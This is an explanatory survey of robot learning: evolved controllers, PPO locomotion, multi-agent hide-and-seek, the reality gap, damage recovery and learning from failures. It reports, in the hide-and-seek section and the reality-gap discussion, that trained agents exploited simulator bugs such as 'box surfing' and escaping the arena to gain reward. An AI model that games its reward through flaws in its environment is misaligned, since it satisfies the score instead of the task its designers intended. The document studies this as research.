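All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, and the program averages the result over the run. V is the average speed of the two wheels, regardless of direction, so the first term rewards speed. Δv is the difference between the wheels' speeds when direction does count. It is 0 when the robot drives straight and 1 when the wheels turn at full speed in opposite directions, so the second term rewards straight movement. The square root makes even slight turning expensive. The strongest reading from any of the eight sensors is i, which approaches 1 when the robot touches something, so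 the third term rewards distance from obstacles. Some invented values show how the terms work together:

| Behaviour | V | Δv | i | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still in the open | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Spins on the spot at full speed | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pushes against a wall with its wheels turning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drives straight along a corridor at half speed | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
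| Does the same in a slight curve | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.32 |

Because the formula multiplies its terms, a robot cannot make up for failing at one by doing well at another. If the formula added them, a robot spinning on the spot would score 1.9 out of a possible 3.

Floreano and Keller report that after fewer than 100 generations, most robots in three separate populations drove round the maze without collisions. The formula has no terms for corners or laps and scores both directions of travel equally, yet the best robots all drove with the six-sensor side in front. Early robots that drove the other way hit corners more often and left fewer descendants.

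The best robots also settled at about half their top speed, although the formula rewards speed, and another 100 generations did not make them faster. When the researchers raised the speed artificially, the robots collided more often. Their sensors updated only every 300 milliseconds, so a robot moving at 10 cm a second would travel 3 cm between readings. Evolution had produced a speed that suited the sensors, which an engineer would have had to work out from their update rate and range.

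*Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* describes a later experiment in which Floreano and Mondada left even more out of the fitness formula, scoring robots only on wheel speed and distance from walls. They gave the Khepera a simulated battery that ran down in 50 steps and recharged instantly on a black patch in one corner. Robots scored poorly on the patch because it lay beside two walls, but they could not score at all with an empty battery. After 200 generations, the best robots explored the arena widely, returned with about 10 per cent of their charge left, and stayed just long enough to turn round. Part of the evolved network represented the robot's location, although nobody had designed it to do so.

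Evolution on hardware is slow. Silva, Correia and Christensen (2016), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, note that the Khepera experiments ran continuously for up to ten days. Those experiments evolved small networks on a robot that could bump into walls without harm, whereas a walking robot that fell over a few thousand times would break before the ten days were up.

### Evolving the body as well

Simulation removes that limit and lets a program change the robot's body from one generation to the next. In 2000, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved robots made of bars, ball joints and motors that lengthened or shortened the bars. Each genome described both the body and the neural network that drove the motors, and fitness was the distance the robot moved across a flat floor. After 300 generations in simulation, Lipson and Pollack 3D-printed the best bodies. As Silva and colleagues point out, people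 still had to attach the motors and electronics by hand.

The printed robots could crawl, though no engineer had chosen their shapes or gaits. Their behaviour was emergent but not adaptive, because they had no sensors and could only repeat a pattern of movement, whatever lay in front of them. The experiment shows that evolution can match a body to a controller for a very simple goal, on a floor that hardly differs from the simulated one.

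### Learning to walk from a reward for moving forward

Reinforcement learning makes fuller use of each run, because it adjusts the probability of every action according to its advantage. But a batch of runs is a small and noisy sample, and a large change based on it can ruin a gait that already works. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm behind many results in simulated robotics, therefore limits each change. In one common version, the program tries to increase, for every action it has recorded,

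the smaller of r × A and clip(r) × A

where A is the action's advantage and r is its new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2. If an action has an advantage of +0.15, making it 10 per cent more likely raises this quantity from 0.15 to 0.165, and making it 20 per cent more likely raises it to 0.18. Going further gains nothing, so the program has no incentive to change the policy drastically on the evidence of one batch.

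Researchers had usually tuned the reward by hand until the simulated body walked in the way they wanted. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, kept the reward simple and varied the ground instead. They trained three simulated bodies with PPO on courses of hurdles, gaps, platforms, walls and rough terrain, with a new course for every run. For a two-legged walker that could only move within a vertical plane, the reward at each moment was

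10v + 0.5n − |h − 1.2| − 10·[h < 0.3] − 0.1‖u‖²

Here v is forward speed, n runs from 1 when the torso is upright to −1 when it is upside down, and h is the torso's height above the feet. The square bracket equals 1 if h is below 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The last term penalises the effort of the motors, u.

The walker learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms, although the reward contains nothing about jumping and penalises crouching. Lowering the torso from 1.2 to 0.8 reduces the reward by 0.4 points at each step, but walking on at a speed of 1 adds 10, while stopping in front of the platform adds nothing for speed, so the surroundings made crouching worthwhile. Some of the walker's sensible posture does come from the reward, which favours staying upright as well as moving forward.

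The walker also learned faster on courses where the hurdles grew gradually taller, since it could clear the low ones by chance and build on that. Policies trained on hurdles tended to cope better with changed friction, weaker motors and slopes than policies trained on flat ground. The humanoid, with 21 powered joints, was less reliable. Its gaits differed greatly between training runs, and some looked absurd. All of this happened in simulation, and the policies received the exact height of the ground ahead, which a physical robot would have to estimate from its cameras or other sensors.

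### Hide-and-seek

An opponent can also supply variety. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had one to three simulated hiders play hide-and-seek against one to three seekers in an arena with movable boxes, two ramps and fixed walls. After a period in which only the hiders could move, the hiders received +1 at each step if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Both sides could grab objects and lock them in place, but they received no direct reward for doing so. The only other scoring rule was a penalty for straying too far outside the arena.

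The teams went through six stages. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives the number of games for the last stage, and Baker and colleagues give the numbers for the other five.

| Games played, in millions | New strategy | Problem that it solved |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away | The basic game |
| About 25 | Hiders lock boxes together into a fort | Seekers can catch a hider in the open |
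| About 100 | Seekers push a ramp to the fort and jump in | Seekers cannot see into the fort |
| About 110 | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena before building | Ramps get seekers over the walls |
| 380 | Seekers take a box to a locked ramp, climb on, and ride the box to the fort | The ramps no longer move |
| 458 | Hiders lock every box before building | Seekers can ride any loose box |

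Each strategy created the problem that the next one solved, so nobody had to design a series of lessons. The researchers had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps.

Agents can ride a box, which Baker and colleagues call "box surfing", because the simulator lets an agent move by applying a force to itself even when it isn't standing on the ground. If the agent grabs the box under its feet and pushes itself forward, the box moves too. A person standing on a crate can't move it this way. The researchers present box surfing as a stage of emergent tool use, and they also list it among the agents' exploits of small inaccuracies in the simulation. Both descriptions are fair, because the agents get the same reward whether they use the arena cleverly or exploit a bug.

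In another exploit, some hiders escaped from the arena behind a shield of boxes. Packt Hub, a technology site that summarised the developers' announcement, adds that hiders used flaws in the contact physics to remove the ramps, and that seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Later experiments of this kind have produced many similar tricks.

In one run that Baker and colleagues report, the teams needed 132 million games, or 31.7 billion time steps, to reach the stage of locking ramps. This took 34 hours on many computers at once. If each step lasted a tenth of a second on physical robots, one arena would need a century. Simulation also provided information that is rarely available when training physical robots. During training, the value function had access to the position of everything in the arena, including what the agents could not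 see. When the researchers restricted it to what each agent could see, the teams never got beyond using ramps.

To test how much of the agents' learning carried over to other tasks, the researchers retrained them on five new ones, such as placing boxes on marked spots. The agents did slightly better than those without hide-and-seek experience on three of the tasks, but were slightly slower to learn to build a shelter around a cylinder. This is a poor result for agents that had already built millions of forts, and it fits Kirsh's complaint that a skill without concepts is hard to reuse.

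Competition does not always produce steady improvement, either. Floreano and Keller describe an earlier contest in which predator robots evolved to catch prey robots. The prey learned to flee, then to wait and back away, then to flee along the walls again, and no strategy lasted. At one point the predators lost the ability to avoid walls, because they nearly always caught the prey before reaching one. Hide-and-seek seems to have escaped such cycles partly because its arena was so varied. All six stages appeared when the teams, boxes, walls and starting positions were random, but only two appeared with one agent on each side, fixed starting positions and no walls. Baker and colleagues doubted that a seventh stage would follow even in the full version.

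Another way to keep a search from getting stuck is to reward novelty. Silva and colleagues give the example of a maze in which a dead end lies close to the goal. Robots selected for ending near the goal collect in the dead end, but if they are selected for ending far from where earlier robots ended, the search spreads through the maze and eventually reaches the goal. Someone still has to decide what counts as different. Baker and colleagues tried a related method that rewarded agents for reaching rarely visited situations. The agents moved boxes a great deal when only the boxes' positions counted, but much less when every detail of the arena counted, because almost anything they did was then new.

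### The reality gap

Box surfing was harmless because nobody intended to build the seekers, but a strategy like this would be useless to a real robot. Suppose a simulator underestimates friction. A stepping gait moves a robot at 3 cm a second both in the simulator and on a real floor, while a sliding gait reaches 4 cm a second in the simulator but only 1 on the floor. An optimiser that compares only simulated speeds will choose the sliding gait. Trying more gaits raises the chance of finding one that benefits from a simulator error, so a longer search can widen the reality gap.

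In *Robots Need Some Education*, Van Diggelen (2025) and his colleagues chose six robot bodies of different shapes and evolved walking controllers for each in simulation. They tested 6,000 controllers in every run and repeated the evolution 31 times per body. They then ran a typical controller from every tenth generation on the physical robot.

On average, the robots shaped like a gecko and a spider moved about 1 cm a second slower in reality than in simulation, and the other four about 2 cm a second slower. Even the simulated robots moved at only a few centimetres a second. For the gecko, the snake and the spider, real speed at first rose along with simulated speed, then fell behind it from about the fiftieth generation. Two others slid across the simulated floor in a way that wasn't possible on the real one. The robots that stepped on four legs transferred best from simulation to reality,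 although six bodies are too few to establish a rule.

The gap tended to grow over the generations for all six bodies, as van Diggelen expected, but the evidence is weak. A straight line through the measurements explained between 0.3 and 56 per cent of their variation, depending on the body. The best controllers also lost no more speed than typical ones, which is odd if the best exploit the simulator most. And if a robot barely moves on the real floor, every gain in simulated speed automatically widens the gap. There is little doubt that the gap is large compared with the speeds involved, but it is much less clear how fast further optimisation widens it.

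### Making the simulator unreliable on purpose

An obvious remedy is to correct the simulator with real recordings, as Swift's team did. But no simulator is exact, and a very detailed one may run too slowly to be useful. Nick Jakobi proposed a cheaper approach in the 1990s, which is to make the simulator's errors useless to the controller. Jakobi, Husbands and Smith (1998), in *Robot Space Exploration by Trial and Error*, summarise it in three rules:

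- Identify the few interactions between robot and surroundings that the behaviour needs, and model only those.
- Vary everything else at random from trial to trial, so much that the only workable strategy is to ignore it.
- Vary the modelled interactions too, enough for controllers to tolerate the difference between model and reality, but not so much that they fail to evolve.

A simulation for a robot that has to drive down a corridor must include how sensor readings fall with distance and how the wheels move the robot. The robot does not need to touch the walls, but the simulation has to do something when it does. A programmer following Jakobi's rules would make the robot bounce off in one trial, stick in the next and spin round in a third, so that no controller could gain an advantage by hitting walls. Similarly, box surfing would probably not have emerged if a grabbed box had sometimes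 moved with the agent on top of it and sometimes stayed put.

Jakobi and colleagues claim that controllers that score reliably under these conditions will almost certainly work on the physical robot. This is plausible for wheeled robots doing simple tasks, where a person can list the interactions that matter. The claim is harder to accept for walking robots, which depend on contact between foot and ground, one of the things simulators model worst. The controller has to rely on that contact, so only the third rule offers any protection.

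Training can also randomise the simulator's physics, a method often called domain randomisation. Each training run uses new random values for quantities such as friction, mass, motor strength and sensor delay, and the policy must do well on average across all the runs. For example, a sliding gait might reach 5 cm a second on a slippery floor, 1 on an ordinary one and 0 on a rough one, while a stepping gait reaches 3 on each. Training only on the slippery floor would favour sliding, but training on all three favours stepping, because it averages 3 cm a second while sliding averages 2.

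In this example, the robot gives up 2 cm a second on slippery floors for a gait that works everywhere. If the range of floors is too wide, training may produce an overcautious gait or none at all. Randomisation also protects only against errors in the quantities that the designers chose to vary. If a simulator has no soft ground, varying the friction will not prepare a robot for mud.

Researchers have since used this approach to train robots that walk outside the laboratory. In 2022, a team at ETH Zurich reported that ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose policy had trained in simulation, completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for human hikers. During training, the team had deliberately introduced errors into the robot's map of the ground, and the policy learned to rely on feedback from the robot's legs where the map was wrong. The hike shows that a policy trained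 in this way can cope with ground that nobody modelled in detail, but measuring its failure rate would take many attempts at the same obstacles.

### Evolving robots that also learn

Evolution changes a population over generations, and learning changes one robot during its life. Combining them seems sensible, especially when bodies evolve. A new robot inherits a mixture of its parents' bodies and a mixture of their controllers, and its controller may not suit its body. Unless the robot can practise first, evolution could discard a good body because it started with the wrong controller.

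Van Diggelen found that learning can also make evolution worse. If robots have only a short time to practise before the program scores them, bodies that learn quickly have an advantage over bodies that would eventually perform better. Suppose a body with two joints reaches 3 cm a second after 50 trials and gets no faster, while a body with eight joints reaches only 1 cm a second after 50 trials but would reach 5 cm a second after a thousand. A program that scores robots after 50 trials will fill the population with two-jointed bodies. Learning also gives each robot more opportunity to fit its movements to the simulator's errors, which widens the reality gap. He concludes that engineers should judge a learning method by its effect on the whole population over many generations, and test it on many bodies instead of one.

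Evolving robots' bodies still requires a simulator. A run of 100 generations with 60 robots each needs 6,000 bodies, and van Diggelen's laboratory took about six hours to build one. Building them all at that rate would take more than four years of work day and night.

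## How does a robot adjust to damage or a changed world within minutes?

A robot that breaks a leg cannot make millions of attempts to learn to walk again. Engineers usually prepare for damage by fitting sensors that diagnose faults and writing a contingency plan for each fault they can foresee. This fails if the diagnosis is wrong or nobody has written the right plan. Newer methods do most of the learning before anything breaks, so that the robot only has to correct a model of its body, pick another gait from a stored collection or estimate a few numbers about the ground.

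### Testing rival models of the body

In 2006, a team at Cornell University built a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. Its program had no plan of how the limbs fitted together, and worked this out by repeating three steps:

1. The robot makes a movement, random at first, and records how its body tilts.
2. The program searches for 15 models of the body, each a small simulation, that would have produced the tilts recorded so far.
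3. The program looks for a movement on which the models disagree as much as possible, and the robot makes that movement next.

Suppose that two models explain all the tilts so far, but one has a limb attached to the body and the other has it attached to another limb. A single new movement will show which is right if one model predicts a tilt of 20° and the other predicts none. After 16 movements, the program used the most accurate model to search for a way of moving forward, which the physical robot then carried out without practice.

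When the team removed the lower part of one leg, the program resumed from its best model, found that the leg was shorter, and produced a different gait that moved the robot forward again. In 30 runs of the whole procedure, choosing movements on which the models disagreed led to the correct body structure more often than choosing them at random. The new gaits fell slightly short of the distance the model predicted, probably in part because friction is hard to simulate. The search after the damage was also easier than the first one, because the team kept the arrangement of the limbs fixed and let only their sizes change. This approach can represent a leg that has snapped off, but not a seized joint.

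### Learning the body from a camera

The Cornell program built its models from rigid limbs, and a soft hand that bends along its whole length has none. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera*, replaced the limbs with a neural network that predicts how every visible point of a robot will move:

δx = J(x, I) · δu

Here δu is a small change in the commands to the motors or air valves, and δx is the resulting movement of the point x. J, the Jacobian, lists how far the point moves for each unit of each command, and the network computes it from the camera image I. For example, a fingertip might rise by 2 mm for each extra unit of pressure in one tube and not at all for extra pressure in another. To raise the fingertip by 4 mm, the controller adds two units of pressure to the first tube. When many points must move at once,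 it searches for the change in commands that best fits all the desired movements.

To train the network, the team sent a robot random commands for two to three hours while 12 cameras filmed it. The network used the picture from one camera to predict the movement that another camera would record, and the training program used the errors to adjust the network. Nobody had to label the robot's parts or specify which motor moved which finger. After training, the system needed only one camera to control the robot, and it made about 12 corrections a second. On a rigid hand with 16 joints, the method brought each joint to within 3° of its target and each fingertip to within 4 mm.

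Li and colleagues then glued a rod carrying 350 g of weights to a soft, wrist-like platform, which made it tilt visibly even at rest. Without retraining or learning a new model of the loaded platform, the controller still completed a rotation and ended 7.3 mm from the target. The camera detected each error and the controller corrected it in the next cycle. This works as long as the commands still push the platform in roughly the predicted direction. A torn finger or a blocked tube could change that direction, and the test did not include such damage.

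MIT CSAIL's *Robots that know themselves*, an account from the team's own laboratory, credits the method with "a kind of bodily self-awareness". That is a generous description, because the method predicts how points move. The same account says that engineers have to repeat the training for each robot, using several cameras, and that the system's lack of touch sensing limits it in tasks that depend on contact.

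### A stored repertoire of gaits

A robot can also recover without finding out what has broken. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot a large collection of gaits and a method for finding one that still worked after damage.

The robot had 18 motors, and 36 numbers specified a gait. Each number could take 21 values, which allows about 4 × 10⁴⁷ gaits, nearly all of them useless. The team therefore sorted gaits by a much shorter description, the share of time that each of the six legs spends on the ground. They rounded each share to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 kinds of gait. An algorithm called MAP-Elites then searched for the fastest gait of every kind:

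1. The program simulates 400 random gaits. It files each one under its kind and keeps only the fastest of each.
2. It picks one of the stored gaits at random, copies it, and gives each of its 36 numbers a 5 per cent chance of changing.
3. It simulates the copy, measures how far the robot gets in five seconds, and works out which kind of gait the copy is.
4. If the map has no gait of that kind, or only a slower one, the program stores the copy there. It then returns to step 2.

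MAP-Elites is a form of artificial evolution that keeps the fastest gait of each kind, even if that gait is slow compared with other kinds. The usual procedure keeps the best gaits overall, which soon resemble each other. Keeping different kinds is useful because a gait that hardly uses the middle left leg, though a poor choice for an intact robot, becomes very useful if the robot loses that leg. The variety also speeds up the search, because a small change to a good gait of one kind often produces a good gait of another. After 40 million simulations, which took about two weeks on one computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits.

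### Choosing the next gait to try

All the predictions in the map come from a simulation of an intact robot on flat ground, so damage makes many of them wrong. The robot finds out which by trying gaits, and each trial also corrects the predictions for similar gaits. The corrections come from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates untested values from tested ones and gives an uncertainty for each estimate. The prediction for a gait x after any number of trials is

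μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(measured − simulated)

P(x) is the distance that gait x covered in the simulation. The bracket lists how far each tested gait missed its own simulated distance. The vector k contains the similarity of x to each tested gait, and the matrix K contains the similarities of the tested gaits to each other, so that two nearly identical trials do not count twice. After a single trial, and ignoring a small allowance for measurement noise, the formula reduces to

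prediction = simulated distance + similarity × error of the tested gait

and the uncertainty σ is √(1 − similarity²). Similarity falls with the difference between two gaits in the legs' time on the ground. With the settings that Cully and colleagues used, it is 0.75 if one leg's share differs by 0.25, 0.39 if it differs by 0.5, and 0.17 if it differs by 0.75.

The next gait to try is the one with the highest value of

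μ(x) + 0.05 × σ(x)

The second term favours gaits that the trials have revealed little about. The search stops after 20 trials, or sooner if the best distance measured so far is at least 90 per cent of the highest prediction left in the map.

Suppose the robot has lost leg 3 and the map holds only four gaits, which differ only in how long that leg is on the ground. The distances are invented, but the rest follows from the formulas. Before the first trial, all four gaits are equally uncertain, so the robot tries gait A, which has the highest simulated distance. It covers 0.4 m instead of the simulated 1.6 m, an error of −1.2 m.

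| Gait | Leg 3 on the ground | Simulated distance | Similarity to A | New prediction | 0.05 × σ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 1.6 m | 1 | 0.40 m | 0 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 m | 0.75 | 0.60 m | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.25 | 1.3 m | 0.39 | 0.83 m | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| D | 0 | 1.1 m | 0.17 | 0.90 m | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The best measured distance, 0.4 m, is well below 90 per cent of 0.90 m, so the search continues with gait D. The robot covers 1.0 m. The prediction for C rises to about 0.90 m, because C resembles D and D did better than expected. No prediction is now higher than D's 1.0 m, so the search stops. The robot has skipped B, the second-best gait in simulation, because A's failure greatly lowered the prediction for B. It has also never tried C, which might have been faster. Stopping at a gait that is good enough saves time but risks missing a better one. The uncertainty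 term can add at most 5 cm here, so it only affects the choice between gaits with nearly equal predictions.

### Six conditions for a six-legged robot

Cully and colleagues tested the physical robot in six conditions, using eight separately made maps and five runs per map, for a total of 240 runs. They compared the results with those of a standard hand-designed gait in which three legs push while the other three swing forward. The speeds after the search are medians.

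| Condition | Hand-designed gait | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Makeshift repair to the tip of one leg | 0.12 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the search took a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds. The team describes recovery as taking less than two minutes, which is right for a typical run, but the slowest 5% took at least 134 seconds. Only 2 of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 trials.

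The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline because its designer assumed six working legs, and the team used it mainly to show that such gaits fail after damage. A more informative comparison is the same kind of search without the map, which searched directly among the 36 numbers and did not find a working gait. The map seems to matter more than exactly how it is sorted, because the results hardly changed when the team described gaits by the tilt of the body instead of the legs' time on the ground.

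The method also worked on a robot arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. The map stored a way of reaching each position. The team damaged the arm in 14 ways, such as locking a joint at 45° or giving it a permanent 45° error. The arm usually came within 5 cm of the centre of the bin in under 30 seconds and fewer than ten trials.

Adami (2015) attributes the speed to the robot's body in *Robots with instincts*, a commentary for *Nature*. Most combinations of motor commands make no sense for a six-legged body, so the useful ones fill a part of the possible space small enough for the robot to search in real time. But Adami finds it hard to imagine the method scaling up to general problem-solving that requires planning in uncertain surroundings, because its designers worked out the algorithm by hand. The objection fits the experiments, in which success was a single number that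 the robot could measure within seconds and a bad trial did almost no harm, whereas a robot on a staircase might not survive eight trials. Adami proposes letting evolution produce what engineers cannot design, and points out that the step that fills the map is already evolutionary.

### Adjusting within half a second

A walking robot that steps from concrete onto mud has no time for even one five-second trial. Domain randomisation would give it a single, often overcautious gait for every floor. *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) trained a policy that changes its gait to suit the ground and the load, and a second network that estimates both from the robot's own movements.

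The training had two phases, both in simulation. In the first, the policy learned to walk by reinforcement learning, using information that no real robot has. A small network condensed 17 values, including the friction of the ground, the weight of the load and the strength of the motors, into eight numbers for the policy. The reward favoured moving forward at up to 0.35 m a second and penalised effort, hard footfalls and jerky movement. With the full penalties from the start, the simulated robot learned to stand still, so the team began with very small penalties and raised them gradually.

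In the second phase, another network, the adaptation module, learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of joint movements and commands. This is possible because a leg responds differently to the same command on ice, on sand or under a heavy load. The module doesn't have to identify the cause, so it can give the same eight numbers for a heavier load and weaker motors if both have the same effect on the legs and call for the same response.

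Kumar and colleagues let the untrained module's bad guesses steer the simulated robot, then used the simulator's correct numbers to train the module on the stumbles that followed. Recordings of a robot that already has the correct numbers contain only good walking, so a module trained on them would guess poorly after the first stumble.

The physical robot had four legs and weighed about 12 kg. The module updated the eight numbers ten times a second, and the policy sent commands a hundred times a second. The robot crossed sand, mud, tall grass and a heap of dirt without failing in any trial. It succeeded in 80 per cent of trials on piles of cement and pebbles, and in 70 per cent when walking down steps on a hiking trail. The training had included no stairs, sinking ground or vegetation.

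This is much faster than choosing among stored gaits, but it handles a narrower range of changes. Training included loads of up to 6 kg and motor strength that varied by 10 per cent in either direction, but nothing like a missing leg. The module also has no way to try something new if its estimate leads to a fall.

### Using earlier attempts as context

A robot can detect a slippery floor from half a second of joint movements, but to learn that it keeps gripping a starfruit in the wrong place, it needs a record of whole attempts and their results. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds such a record to existing vision-language-action models. An extra module stores what the robot observed, what it did and what reward it received, and this memory influences its next movements. All parameters stay fixed while the robot is in use.

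A memory helps only if the model has learned to use it. In simulation, the team trained a VLA by reinforcement learning and stored its attempts in order, from clumsy early ones to better later ones. They then trained the new module to predict the next action from everything that came before it. Since the later actions in each history are better, the module learns to continue the improvement. For the physical robot, they built a similar sequence with an operator who at first made no corrections, then corrected the first third of each attempt, then two thirds, and finally all of it.

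On 12 simulated tasks, average success rose from 50.9 per cent for the original model to 63.4 per cent. The gain was 17.6 percentage points on the six tasks the histories came from and 7.3 points on the other six, so part of the ability to use experience carried over to new tasks. Reinforcement learning that changed the model's parameters averaged 60.0 per cent.

The evidence from the physical robot is more limited. An arm had to put an apple, a starfruit or a grape into a bowl or onto a plate, with 15 runs for each fruit and four attempts in each run. The original model succeeded in 21 of the 45 runs. The model with memory succeeded in 19 on the first attempt, 22 on the second, 27 on the third and 28 on the fourth. Results improved most clearly for the starfruit, from 4 successes out of 15 on the first attempt to 10 on the fourth, while results for the grape went up and down. The model with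 memory may have started lower because the added module does some harm before it has any experience to use. Its final lead of seven runs over the original model is encouraging, but a difference of that size in 45 runs could be due to chance.

Another experiment better isolates the use of reward. The robot had to put a power adapter "into the plate", but there was a green plate and a yellow one, and it received a reward for only one of them. Neither the instruction nor the picture showed which, so the robot could do better than guessing only by using the result of an earlier attempt. Success rose quickly after the first attempt, but the lesson was very simple, since a robot that fails with one plate only has to choose the other.

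### Backing up and trying again

Many demonstrations show a person doing a task correctly, but few show how to recover from a mistake, so a VLA that drops something or knocks it over is in a situation its training hardly covered. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026), doubling the time limit for three VLAs on a set of long simulated tasks raised success by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points.

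One remedy is to retrain the VLA on recordings of failures and recoveries. Landeg and Tambe instead left the VLA unchanged and trained a small network to estimate, from the VLA's internal signals, the probability that the current attempt would fail. This took about 8,000 to 20,000 simulated attempts per VLA, labelled only as successes or failures. If the estimate passes a threshold, such as 97 per cent, a controller takes over and moves the arm back along its recent path. The VLA then tries again from there, up to three times.

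The controller reverses the movements the arm actually made, not the ones the VLA commanded. If the VLA commanded the arm to move down 5 cm but the table stopped it after 1 cm, reversing the command would lift the arm 4 cm too far. The gripper also repeats its commands in reverse, so it opens as the arm moves back past the point where it gripped an object.

With the longer time limit in both cases, backing up raised success on the long tasks from 61.0 to 68.4 per cent for SmolVLA, the smallest of the three models, from 85.3 to 92.4 per cent for π0-FAST, and from 94.7 to 96.3 per cent for π0.5. On three sets of shorter tasks, the changes were mostly small and a few were slightly negative. Landeg and Tambe explain the trade-off with a simple formula:

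change in success = cF − bS

F and S are the shares of attempts that would fail and succeed without help, c is the share of failures that backing up rescues, and b is the share of successes that it spoils. On one set of short tasks, π0.5 succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time without help. Spoiling 1 per cent of those successes would lower the success rate by 0.99 percentage points, while rescuing every failure would raise it by only 0.8. On the long tasks, one combination of a lower threshold and longer retreats made π0.5 perform worse than it did without help.

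All of these results come from simulation. Backing up moves only the arm, so it doesn't put a fallen cup back in place, and the arm may push the cup further on the way back. The second attempt uses the same policy as the first, so it succeeds only if a slightly different start or some randomness in the policy changes the outcome. The recovery resembles the way Brooks's robot got away from the wall, except that the arm keeps the same goal.

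### Judging an attempt without a person

A robot that adjusts on its own also needs a way to tell a good attempt from a bad one. In his Bologna doctoral thesis, *Online Adaptation of Autonomous Robots*, Baldini (2026) counts self-evaluation and re-evaluation among the essential conditions for adaptation during use. Re-evaluation means measuring a behaviour again instead of relying on its old score. Baldini also warns of "situationality", where outside factors determine the score whatever the robot does. For instance, a gait tested downhill looks better than it is. He considers methods for changing behaviour during use to be still at an early stage.

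The six-legged robot measured its speed with a depth camera, which sometimes gave absurd readings when the robot flipped over. The team counted any distance below zero or above two metres as zero. If the camera reported far too short a distance for a good gait, the search moved on to another one, which does little harm when there are thousands of others. The user had to set how large a drop in speed would start a search, and Cully and colleagues list automating that choice as a question for future research.

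The methods for VLAs depend on less direct measurements. In the experiment with the plates, the robot received a score of 1 or 0 after each attempt. In a home, a person or another system would have to supply that score. Landeg and Tambe's predictor for π0.5 flagged 80 per cent of failing attempts at the threshold they used, with false alarms in 2 per cent of successful ones. At a lower threshold it flagged 96 per cent of failing attempts, but false alarms tripled. Rapid motor adaptation needs no score after training, but without one it cannot detect when its adjustments are making matters worse.

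### What remains after the run

| Method | Prepared in advance | Changes during the run | Lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-modelling at Cornell | A program that builds and tests models of the body | The models, then the gait | Nothing at once, since the next search starts from the latest model |
| Control from a camera (Li and colleagues) | A network trained on hours of film of the same robot | The commands, about 12 times a second | Every correction |
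| Stored gaits (Cully and colleagues) | A map of about 13,000 gaits | The predictions and the choice of gait | The corrected predictions, since each search starts from the original map |
| Rapid motor adaptation (Kumar and colleagues) | A policy and an adaptation module | Eight numbers | Everything older than half a second |
| Memory of attempts (Shi and colleagues) | A VLA and a module trained on histories of improvement | The memory | The memory, unless someone saves it |
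| Backing up (Landeg and Tambe) | A VLA and a failure predictor | The position of the arm | The record of the arm's path |

Forgetting is useful when the change is temporary. After the six-legged robot's leg was repaired, the original map was nearly right again, and the robot found a fast gait in about half a minute. If it had permanently changed the map to suit the missing leg, it would first have had to undo that change. If the damage is permanent, though, a robot that forgets starts its next search with predictions it has already found to be wrong.

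Shi and colleagues tested whether a robot's memory from one run of a simulated task would help it in another run of the same task, with the objects in different positions. Loading the saved memory at the start of the new run raised the initial success rate from about 55 to 70 per cent for adjusting a bottle, and from about 65 to 85 per cent for placing a cup.

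## How do robots learn from the mistakes they make on real tasks?

Developers let a robot attempt a task many times, record what happens, and retrain its policy on the recordings. Retraining changes the policy's parameters, so the robot retains what it learned, which it doesn't do when it only switches to another gait or backs up its arm. In experiments by the company Physical Intelligence, robots that made espresso and folded laundry roughly halved their failures this way. People still did much of the work by judging the attempts, correcting some of them, and putting the objects back for the next try.

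### Why copying people is not enough

Demonstrations rarely show a VLA how to recover from a mistake. People do fumble grasps and bump into things while recording, but developers typically discard those attempts as noise (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025, *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*).

Even a small error can take a robot into a situation that the remaining recordings do not cover. *FailPatch* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that approached a green block slightly out of line, missed it and failed the task. With a small correction at the same point, the arm grasped the block and finished the task.

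Suppose that a policy makes a slip with a small probability ε at each step, and that it cannot recover, so every later step is wasted. In a task of T steps, a slip at step t wastes T − t steps. The expected number of wasted steps is about

ε × [(T − 1) + (T − 2) + … + 1] ≈ εT²/2

If a robot has a 0.001 chance of slipping at each step (ε) and cannot recover, it wastes about 5 steps on average in a 100-step task and about 20 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length quadruples the waste. If it could recover from each slip within one step, it would waste only 0.1 and 0.2 steps on average. These invented numbers show why compounding errors hurt long tasks most, and why learning to recover can help more than copying people slightly more exactly. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) adds that a policy trained only by imitation can at best perform as well as its demonstrations.

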